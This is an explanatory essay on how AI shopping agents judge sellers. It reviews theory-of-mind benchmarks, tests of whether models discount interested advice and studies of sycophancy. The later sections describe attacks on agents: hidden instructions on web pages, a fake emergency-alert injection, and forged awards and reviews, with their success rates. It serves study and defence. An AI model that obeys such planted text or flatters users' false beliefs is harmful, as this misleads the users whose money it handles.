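Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test. They gave the model a goal, such as making Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, to achieve by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Six models attempted 600 such tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The researchers also turned each task into a finished story with questions about what everyone believed, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly. The table shows results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

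| Model | Answered the questions | Achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Someone choosing a model by its answers would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro and rejected GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was by far the best at acting and the only model to outperform the human participants. GPT-5 completed 74 tasks after failing the matching questions. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that training models to work as agents may make problems easier for them when posed as tasks rather than questions.

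GPT-5's results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, even though the underlying tasks were the same. Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may rely partly on word associations. The characters in their tests also did whatever the model told them, but an agent can't expect a seller to do the same.

#### Keeping one's own knowledge separate

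In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models allow for what a partner doesn't know. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and try to choose the same one without communicating. Suppose a baker and a sailor see "flour", "anchor", "salt" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "salt" is the sensible choice because it relates to both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "anchor", because the sailor can't guess that his partner is a baker and the baker should realise this. If neither knows, both should choose "house", a common word unrelated to either job.

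Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when both players knew or when only one did. Most of the 14 models chose it in only about 20% to 30% of the games where one player knew. Usually the better-informed player made the mistake, choosing a word that made sense only if its partner knew as much as it did. In a purchase, an agent that makes this mistake might offer too much because it assumes the seller already knows the $550 limit. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge.

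#### Why a score of zero can mislead

The worst result comes from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tasks in a simulated house where several agents must work together, although each has private information and can send only a few messages. None of the seven models completed any of the harder tasks in all three attempts, yet the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. The researchers had checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all their information. They traced 93% of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as not telling a partner something important.

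The score of zero understates the models' ability. Juneja and colleagues generated the harder tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed, and they counted a task as a success only if a model completed it in all three attempts. Gemini Pro succeeded in about 7% of single attempts at these tasks and 39% of attempts at the standard ones. On the standard tasks, it correctly answered only 28% of the questions about its partners' knowledge, so it did better at acting than at answering, as GPT-5 had in the study by Slater and colleagues. Because a model can be better at either stating beliefs or acting on them, a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

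### Mental-state reasoning or learned patterns?

De Haan and colleagues cite a standard under which a valid theory-of-mind test must require subjects to distinguish someone else's mental state from their own, and must be impossible to pass by simpler means. The Sally-Anne story probably fails the second condition for language models, because they were trained on many versions of it. *ToMBench* compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.

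The errors on altered stories support this comparison. A model that tracked what Adu could see would not predict that he would go to the chest, and one that tracked Mary's beliefs would not blame her for buying the chips. But memorised answers alone would not have earned Claude 71% on new stories or let GPT-5 plan what other characters would see. De Haan and colleagues propose that models could already solve many of these problems and that training them to reason has made them more consistent. The success of reminders in *SimpleToM* fits this view. The evidence seems to favour a real but unreliable ability that familiar wording can easily disrupt.

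An agent that only has to predict what someone will do may not need to represent their reasons. In *Position*, which calls most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken", Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could predict someone perfectly by tracking something that always accompanies their real reasons. They see no practical importance in whether the model represents those reasons if its predictions are right. Similarly, a buyer who has learned that sellers usually accept less after two price cuts can make good offers without knowing why.

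Relying on a pattern in sellers' price cuts works only while the pattern holds, and sellers can stage cuts once they learn that agents rely on them. An agent that considers why a seller cut his price, and what he expects buyers to infer, may notice that the cut was staged. It can still be wrong, because much of what it knows about the seller comes from the seller. A model's score on altered theory-of-mind stories is therefore probably a better guide to how it will perform in a marketplace than its average score on familiar ones.

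#### Adapting to a live partner

Riemer and colleagues' main complaint is that a correct prediction is useless unless the model acts on it. They call predicting another agent's behaviour *literal* theory of mind and adapting to it *functional* theory of mind. They measure the second by *regret*:

regret = total reward from the best possible play − total reward received

If the seller would have accepted $460 and the agent pays $480, its regret is $20, even if it predicted his lowest price exactly.

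In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1, so choosing at random would give an average regret of 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted 92% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.86. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. A later model, Llama 3 70B, had a regret of 0.24 even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. A small program that learned the game from scratch had a regret of 0.08.

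These models are old. A newer reasoning model, a smaller version of DeepSeek R1, did about as well as the program against the same kind of opponent, even though it predicted only 64% of the moves. But against a partner that reacted to its play, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program. Riemer and colleagues accept that training on such games would easily fix the problem. But companies don't usually retrain a model for each person it deals with, so the model has to adapt during the conversation.

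They also accept that prediction alone is enough when a person will make the decision. A user who asks, "Does this seller sound desperate?" needs only a good answer. If the same user lets the agent spend $500, the agent's actions matter more than its opinion of the seller.

Even the interactive tests leave out much of what makes sellers difficult. The word game's players want the same result, and a rock-paper-scissors opponent that never changes its move isn't trying to deceive anyone. The laptop's seller can change his story when he sees the agent doubts it, so good results with cooperative or predictable partners are only weak evidence of how an agent will handle the seller.

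Developers can still use the *SimpleToM* reminder as an easy precaution. Before the agent replies to an offer, they can have it write down what the seller has seen, what he seems to want and what he probably believes about the buyer, then give the model those notes when it decides. The agent should mark which entries come only from the seller's messages. For the $480 offer, it might record that the seller has not seen the user's limit, that he cut the price twice before the agent wrote to him, and that only he says the checkout is broken.

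## Whether language models discount interested advice

An agent that has noted what a seller wants still has to consider it when deciding how far to believe him. Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on whether language models do this. The first tested whether a model treats advice differently from information it comes across by accident. The other two compared models with Oktar and colleagues' Bayesian account of a vigilant reader, first on short invented scenarios and then on real advertising.

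### Advice and spied answers

The first experiment adapted a game that Watson and Morgan designed for people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. The second player's pictures are harder but have the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first player and can revise the guess. Sometimes the number is advice, and the first player is free to lie. At other times it is the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied" on. In the laptop case, the seller's claim of "barely used" is like the advice, and his price history is like the spied answer.

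GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against a copy of itself, in 30 games of 20 pictures per condition. Both moved significantly less toward advice than toward spied answers. They also moved further when the players shared their winnings than when only the better player got paid, and this difference was larger for the models than for people. The results were similar when the researchers used squares, triangles and stars in other colours.

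The test was easy in one respect because the researchers told the second player that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the real answer. Marketplace listings rarely come with such a warning. A model could do fairly well by following it, although its response to the payoffs suggests that it also accounted for the other player's incentives.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them more trusting. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number, while people had moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers. This may have been sensible, though Wu and colleagues treat it as a lapse in vigilance. GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than 20% of the time and Claude's just over 40%, against 55% for people, so the models had more reason to rely on a player with a clearer picture. Watson and Morgan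 also note that people often underuse what others can tell them, so human behaviour isn't an ideal standard here.

### Sixteen advisers

The second experiment tested ten language models on Oktar and colleagues' three scenarios, each with 16 combinations of adviser and payment. In the medical scenario, for example, a doctor recommended a drug. The doctor ranged from a stranger found online to the patient's mother, and the drug's maker had paid the doctor between $0 and $10,000. The model rated the drug from 0 to 100.

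As in the human experiment, the Bayesian account's predictions came from each model's own ratings of each adviser's concern and each payment's importance, collected in separate conversations. The table shows how closely the models' quality ratings correlated with those predictions and with people's ratings, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Model | Correlation with the Bayesian account | Correlation with people |
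|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the small models did worst. o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the large ordinary models, although their developers had trained them to reason at length before answering. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because asking the ordinary models to think step by step made no significant difference. The results for the three reasoning models are also less certain, because the researchers ran them only 10 times per scenario and the others at least 40 times.

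The model's role mattered too. In half the prompts, the model was the customer or patient. In the rest, a user described the advice they had received and asked the model what it thought. GPT-4o did about equally well in both roles. But o1's correlation with the Bayesian account fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when it was advising a user, o3-mini's fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.79 to −0.14.

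Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as completely insensitive to trustworthiness and incentives in the advising role. That seems too strong, because its ratings still correlated with people's at 0.45. But the drop in correlation is a warning for anyone choosing a model for a shopping agent, because a model may be less careful with a user's money than when it imagines spending its own.

### Three hundred sponsorships

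The third experiment used 300 randomly selected segments in which YouTube creators interrupt a video to praise a sponsor's product. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the brand names with general descriptions so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the brands. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated each product's quality, how much the deal benefited the creator, and how much the creator cared about viewers.

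The three models had scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on the invented scenarios. On the sponsorships, their correlations with the Bayesian account ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, depending on the model, its role and whether it reasoned first.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, with particular attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model, role and reasoning, significantly so in eight. The highest correlation was 0.31, up from −0.01, for GPT-4o advising a user without reasoning first. With GPT-4o, the added sentence worked better than a reminder about bias in all four combinations of role and reasoning, and better than a reminder about the speaker's likely goals in three.

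Correlations were lower for longer advertisements, even with the added sentence. When GPT-4o answered as the viewer without reasoning first, for example, its correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and about zero for the longest. Correlations were higher for the shorter transcripts in ten of 12 comparisons and zero for both lengths in the other two.

Six of the 24 correlations look suspicious because they are zero to at least 14 decimal places, which real ratings would almost never produce. Perhaps the fitted Bayesian account predicted the same quality for every video in those groups. The eight comparisons without any of these zeros all favour the shorter transcripts, so the finding probably holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

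### What the correlation measures

As in the human experiments, a high correlation shows that the ratings are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues also didn't check whether the products were any good. Suppose an agent decides that a dishonest laptop seller cares deeply about his buyers, and therefore believes the battery figure he gives. Its ratings would fit the Bayesian account very well, but the user would end up with a laptop whose battery is worn out.

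A model can be consistent in this way and still make serious mistakes about sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models changed their beliefs more in response to more reliable sources. The size of the change correlated only very weakly with an outside measure of reliability (0.089), but more strongly with the models' own estimates (0.46). So the models acted on their estimates to some extent, but the estimates were poor. A source's popularity influenced the models more than its reliability did.

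That study measured reliability in general, not selfish motives. In its main design, a user reported what a source had said, so a model might reasonably have doubted the report. But the same problem could affect the sponsorship experiment, because a creator with a large audience might seem more trustworthy than he is.

A low correlation is hard to interpret too. The Bayesian account includes only the speaker's motives, while an advertisement also contains evidence about the product and about what the speaker knows. If a computer repairer and a cook receive the same fee to praise a laptop, a sensible viewer will give more weight to the repairer. That would lower the correlation even though the viewer made no mistake. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A fairer standard might combine knowledge and intent, as Shafto and colleagues do in their model of how children decide whom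 to trust.

The experiment also gave the models different information for different ratings. They judged how much a creator cared about viewers from the video's title and the channel's name and description, without seeing the advertisement. If a creator admitted a flaw in the product during the advertisement, a model might reasonably think better of the product, but its trust rating could not reflect the admission. The researchers did not ask people to rate the same advertisements, so it is unclear whether a careful person would have scored much higher than 0.19.

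### Evidence from newer models

The models in all three experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on current ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the closest test in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, to someone the user had asked, or to a more authoritative source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

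The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed the user more often than an unnamed third party. When the researchers described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed it more often as the figure rose. Recent models therefore adjust to what they read about a source, as GPT-4o did with the 16 advisers. But nobody in these questions stood to gain from a wrong answer, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would treat a salesman.

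They do suggest how a seller might take advantage. The "professor" was only a phrase in the prompt, and a laptop seller can as easily write that a technician has checked the battery. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of expressing a belief persuade models more consistently than others. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes research in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but reversed this preference when a less credible source repeated its claim several times. A seller who puts the 90% figure in his listing title, description and reply may therefore gain credibility without providing more evidence.

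### When the user repeats the seller's claim

The seller's claims can also reach the agent through the user, who might write, "I love this one, and he says it's barely used. Good deal?" A model that tends to agree with its user may go along with both the user's enthusiasm and the seller's claim. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user *sycophancy*. They often attribute it to training on human ratings, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

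Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree in order to please a user who is watching. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. They also checked that the models understood the difference and could act on it when it mattered. The user's false belief influenced the models by about the same amount in both cases. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply flattering an audience. It doesn't rule out training as the cause, because a habit learned by pleasing people could persist when nobody is watching.

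Another possibility is that models misjudge what users want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind a message. Some messages came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini used the phrase "seeking validation" in more than a quarter of their descriptions.

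The researchers then found internal patterns that corresponded to such assumptions, and could make models more or less sycophantic by adjusting them. They also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from a person asked the same question. Models may offer unwanted reassurance because they learn from conversations between people. But the remedy isn't obvious, because strengthening the assumption that a user wanted objectivity made models more sycophantic.

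These messages were mostly about people's own lives, but a model could similarly mistake a shopper's question about a laptop for a request for encouragement. That might help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so much worse when advising a user, though Cheng and colleagues did not test that model or any shopping task.

### Too much suspicion

An agent can also discount advice too much. *Under the Influence* points out that persuasion can be benevolent, as in teaching. A good teacher chooses examples to help the learner, so a learner who recognises this can infer more from them than from random examples. If a repair guide for the user's laptop warns only about the hinge and the battery, a reader who trusts its author can infer that the other parts rarely fail. Alister and colleagues note that assumptions about other people's knowledge and intentions let people draw accurate conclusions from limited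 data.

In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether models recognise a teacher's intentions. They describe versions of the three experiments set in translation lessons, where a model sees either a teacher's deliberate correction or the teacher's own attempt, revealed by accident. They also wrote a prompt that asks the model to consider the teacher's aims and incentives.

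Their scoring undermines the result. When teacher and student shared a goal and the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o moved 42% of the way toward a correction and 65% toward an accidental glimpse of the teacher's own attempt. With the new prompt, the figures were 38% and 71%, which the researchers count as an improvement. But a cooperative teacher's deliberate correction should usually be worth at least as much as a glimpse. The prompt seems to have encouraged the blanket scepticism the researchers set out to avoid.

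The paper's other figures can't serve as a second measurement of vigilance either. Its correlations for ten models without the new prompt match those of Wu and colleagues to the third decimal place, although the tasks are supposed to be different.

Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence of the downside of suspicion. In one comparison, half the questions were ones that a model had first answered wrongly, and the researchers added a sentence supporting the right answer to each. Claude Opus 5 seemed much harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many correct suggestions. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet, and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones from the credible source.

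Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. Models instructed not to defer to the user also responded less to credible sources. In two small open models with billions of weights, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with the user. The models then agreed with users less, but also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. A developer who trains an agent to resist sales talk should therefore check that it still relies on genuine inspection reports.

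### Why scores fell on real advertisements

Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in real advertisements distracts models from the speaker's motives. The lower correlations for long transcripts fit this explanation, but the researchers compared different advertisements, not longer and shorter versions of the same ones. Longer advertisements probably also contain more information about the product, which a sensible reader would take into account. Length also cannot explain most of the drop, because even the best result on short transcripts was 0.39, far below the scores on the invented scenarios.

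The models may also have struggled because they had to work out the incentives themselves. The credit card scenario states exactly what the adviser will earn, but creators rarely say what a sponsor paid them. The models improved after the reminder, which suggests they could infer something about the creator's motives but often failed to use it, as in *SimpleToM*. But the researchers appear to have added the reminder to the questions about trust and payment as well, which weakens this evidence. The reminder may have changed the ratings that went into the Bayesian account, and not just how the models used them.

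Training that rewards agreement explains the drop less convincingly. The same models read both the scenarios and the advertisements, so something about the advertisements would have to trigger the habit of agreeing. If the models were trying to please a user, they should also have done worse when advising one than when answering as the viewer, but without the reminder they did better when advising in four of six comparisons.

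Part of the drop may be statistical and have little to do with how the models read. The invented advisers ranged from strangers to romantic partners, and their payments ranged from nothing to large sums. The YouTube creators were all strangers with a sponsor, so their motives probably differed much less, while the products they promoted differed more.

Suppose the advisers' motives make a model's quality ratings vary by 20 points and unrelated factors make them vary by 9, measured as standard deviations. The correlation between the ratings and the part due to motives is then

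20 / √(20² + 9²) = 0.91

Now suppose the same model rates advertisements from creators with similar motives. Motives make its ratings vary by only 3 points, while differences between the products make them vary by 15:

3 / √(3² + 15²) = 0.20

The model would respond just as strongly to a given difference in motives, but its correlation would fall, in this illustration, from 0.91 to 0.20. The effect also can't easily explain why the reminder helped, since the advertisements stayed the same.

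A fairly simple experiment could show how much each cause contributed, which the existing data can't. Researchers could take one laptop advertisement and vary only whether it mentions the creator's fee, how large that fee is, and whether it includes 500 words of irrelevant chat. They could measure how many points the model's rating falls when the fee rises from $100 to $10,000. If it fell by as much as in a short invented scenario, the low correlations would probably be a statistical effect. If it fell only in the version without the chat, distraction would be the better explanation. To test whether models can infer an unstated fee, the researchers could replace the figure with clues such as the size of the channel's audience. They should also show the same advertisements to people to find out how much a careful reader would discount them.

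## Manipulation by sellers

A shopper who knows that a sponsor paid for a review can discount the praise. Some sellers try to prevent this by forging the evidence that a careful shopper would check, or by exploiting quirks in the software that reads for the shopper. People usually call these tactics manipulation, but they also use the word for almost any sales pitch that works. An agent that applied the word that broadly would turn away many honest sellers.

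### Persuasion, exaggeration, lies and manipulation

A seller persuades when he gives the buyer reasons, for example by posting a genuine battery report. He exaggerates when he overstates something partly true, and he lies when he says something he believes is false, hoping the buyer will believe it. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or misleads the reader's judgement instead of informing it. The categories overlap, since a lie is one way of misleading someone.

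Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised 2026), most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are rarely hidden.

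Robert Noggle proposed a version of the trickery view in 1996. He argued that there are standards for beliefs, emotions and attention, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief should be true, for instance, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Nagging doesn't fit this view well either, so some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite the two by arguing that both work through mistakes, because someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement.

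These definitions lead to different conclusions about lines that might appear in a laptop listing. "Best laptop in town" is an exaggeration, but it seldom gives anyone a false belief because buyers know the seller has not compared every laptop in town. It would be closer to trickery if the seller expected readers to take it literally. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, argues that text full of superlatives or authoritative phrases, such as "the industry-standard solution", can bias a model's summary of a page even when the text contains no commands. A boast that is harmless to a person could therefore mislead an agent, especially if the page repeats it in many different ways.

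"Certified by the manufacturer" is a lie if the manufacturer never saw the laptop, and on the trickery view it is also manipulation. It is the easiest of these lines to deal with if the agent can look up the certificate.

A seller's claim that a product is the "winner of a design award" could be true but useless to the buyer if the award was for the packaging. The buyer would believe nothing false but might pay less attention to the product's hinge. Noggle's standard for attention explains what is wrong with this distraction. The agent can't tell whether the seller intended it or is just proud of the award, but it can give the award no weight either way.

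Agents can read text on a seller's page that is invisible to the user. Plenty of this text is honest, such as the picture descriptions that websites include for blind visitors. Whether the seller would mind the user seeing the text is a better test of his intentions than whether it is hidden. He would have no reason to hide "silver laptop, lid open", but he would probably not want the user to see an instruction for shopping agents to reject every other laptop. Such an instruction has no authority over the agent, though it can still affect what the agent writes. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which concealed instructions changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

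Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition will separate manipulation from other influence, because cases only resemble one another in varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying what seems objectionable about the influence matters more than agreeing on a definition. Her approach suits an agent well, because the agent doesn't have to classify the line about the award as long as it notices that the award has nothing to do with the battery.

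### Exploiting a bias in the software

Most philosophical work on manipulation concerns human victims. Suppose a seller learns that a popular shopping agent tends to buy from whoever answers first, and sets up a program that replies within a second. He has said nothing false and exploited no human weakness.

A seller manipulates a user's decision if he uses a tactic that changes the agent's choice for reasons the user would reject, because the agent chooses on the user's behalf. This is true even if the agent has no judgement to bypass. Similarly, a seller who tampers with a buyer's scales cheats the buyer, even though the scales have no judgement.

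The seller might reply that somebody has to answer first, so an agent with this bias will always favour someone. Defenders of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, a man on a crowded train. Some bumping is inevitable there, but this doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

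A seller who never learns about the bias is harder to judge. He might use software that tries many descriptions and keeps whichever sells best. He fits Michael Klenk's definition of a manipulator as someone who disregards whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the target. A seller who answers quickly because buyers dislike waiting is doing something different, even if he benefits from the same bias.

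The agent should ask whether the user has any reason to care about the feature that swayed its choice. If the user is buying a laptop, a seller's quick reply is weak evidence that the laptop will ship promptly, so the agent should give the reply a little weight. It should ignore a listing's position on the page unless the site ranks listings by something the user values.

Scholars have long disputed how much non-informational advertising sways people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Michael Phillips argued in 1997 that critics like him vastly overestimate its power. Researchers can study the effect on agents more directly by changing a listing at random and counting the sales.

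### Fake credentials in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with a colleague from Arizona State University. Some agents shopped for customers, and others sold on behalf of invented Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The shopping agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

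utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, so buying a cheap meal without the required outdoor seating was worse than buying no meal.

For the manipulation tests, the researchers wrote deceptive business descriptions. One listed fake awards and certifications, another invented reviews and thousands of satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. They also tried two injected instructions. The basic one told agents always to choose this business. The strong one imitated an emergency alert and said authorities had closed or were investigating its competitors. The researchers measured success by the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three.

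These manipulations barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the manipulating business less than one payment on average in most tests, although the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 for restaurants. The older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injected instructions often diverted all their payments, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or popularity.

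The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the lies. The customers wanted particular dishes and features at the lowest price, so even a genuine award would have been irrelevant to them. None of the businesses in the experiment had real credentials either, so an agent that ignored every claim about reputation would have done as well as one that could tell true claims from false ones. Only the second agent would be much help to a user choosing between refurbished laptops. Payments are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a customer could pay the dishonest restaurant and still get the meal they wanted.

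#### The first offer usually won

Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, including those that had resisted the fake awards. Agents accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o accepted the first offer every time.

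Taking the first offer may have done the simulated customers little harm. The competing offers may have been identical, as the three businesses were in a related test of whether agents preferred those at the top of the search results. In a real market, better offers can arrive later, and Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from replying fast than from improving what they sell. An agent buying a laptop could avoid most of the problem by waiting a fixed period, such as a day, before comparing offers.

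Agents also made worse choices when they had more options. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might exploit this by posting dozens of nearly identical listings, though the study didn't test that tactic.

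The market was also artificial in that sellers could not revise a trick that had failed and agents could not learn to avoid a business that had cheated them.

### Labels, positions and reviews

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how agents choose between products. They built ACES, a mock shopping site that showed an agent eight listings in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In about 4,000 trials per model, they shuffled the listings and randomly varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave some listings a label at random, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", so any consistent change in sales was due to the label and not to the product.

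They then fitted a statistical model that gives each listing a score, U, based on its features:

P(agent picks a listing) = exp(U) / (sum of exp(U) over all eight listings)

Adding an amount to a listing's score multiplies its odds by exp(that amount). With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and the label raises them to 2.9 to 9, which is a 24% chance.

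The table shows how several changes would affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The figures for position, reviews and price come from applying this calculation to the study's estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
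| Rating up by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price down by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

All three models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, as a vigilant reader might be. But advertisers usually pay for a better position too. If a payment moved a product from the bottom row to the top, its chance of being chosen would still rise, despite the label, from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, though only to 11% with Gemini. An agent can therefore discount a product for being sponsored and still favor it because of its position.

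With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who received the "Overall Pick" label could raise his price by 92% without losing sales, according to the study's estimates. The models couldn't know that the researchers had assigned the label at random, and on a real site it might carry information, since a marketplace sees complaints and returns. Even so, a label from a company that earns commission is a weak reason to pay nearly double. An agent should also check that the label came from the site and not from the seller, who could write "top pick" in his own title.

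Labelling a product as nearly sold out had no clear effect on whether Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 bought it, and it made Gemini less likely to buy it. This is some evidence that not every trick sellers believe works on people also works on AI agents.

#### The value of fake reviews

These estimates help explain why a seller would buy fake reviews. With all three models, doubling the number of reviews helped a product more than cutting its price by 10%. Raising the average rating by only 0.1 helped even more. With GPT-4.1, that increase was worth as much to the seller as being able to charge 67% more.

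At that rate, a seller of refurbished laptops who inflated his rating by 0.1 could charge $835 for a $500 machine and sell just as many. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the estimate may not hold for such a large price increase or for laptops, which the study didn't include. The user's $550 limit would also rule out a price of $835, but the seller could still add $50.

An agent can reasonably prefer a product with more and better reviews if the reviews are honest. The agents in this study saw only the rating and the number of reviews, so they could not look for signs that reviews came from the same source, such as repeated phrases. An agent on a real site can read the reviews, and should do so before paying extra for a slightly higher rating.

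#### Descriptions rewritten to please an agent

Allouah and colleagues also tested what sellers could gain by rewording their product descriptions. They picked one product in each category and gave a second AI model the product's description, a screenshot of the page and every product's share of sales. They asked this model to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then ran 200 trials with each description, using the same page arrangements for both.

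The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, but the gains in the rest were large, such as 15 points for toilet paper with Claude Sonnet 4 and 24 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini.

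Some of these rewrites may have helped the buyer. If the old description left out that the cover fits a particular phone, adding this gives an agent a good reason to choose the cover. Other rewrites may have worked only because a model tends to favor a certain kind of phrase. A seller can't tell the two apart from sales figures, and one who looks only at sales will keep both. Under Klenk's definition, a seller who doesn't care which kind of rewrite he has made is manipulating buyers, even if every word is true.

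An agent can protect itself by copying the facts from each listing into a table before comparing them. It would record the processor, memory, battery health, price and return policy, and leave out adjectives. Rewriting a description could then help a seller only by supplying facts. The agent would still have to judge whether the facts were true, and a seller could still choose which ones to mention.

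Most of the study's tests had no right answer, so it can't show whether the models chose badly. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same trials on people, who also respond to position and endorsements. Their agents worked from a single page with no product details to open, and the standard instructions asked for something suitable for a typical person. When the researchers told agents to prioritise price, price affected their choices more and "Overall Pick" affected them less. An agent may therefore be harder to sway when the user explains what they want.

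### Deceptive pages and planted recommendations

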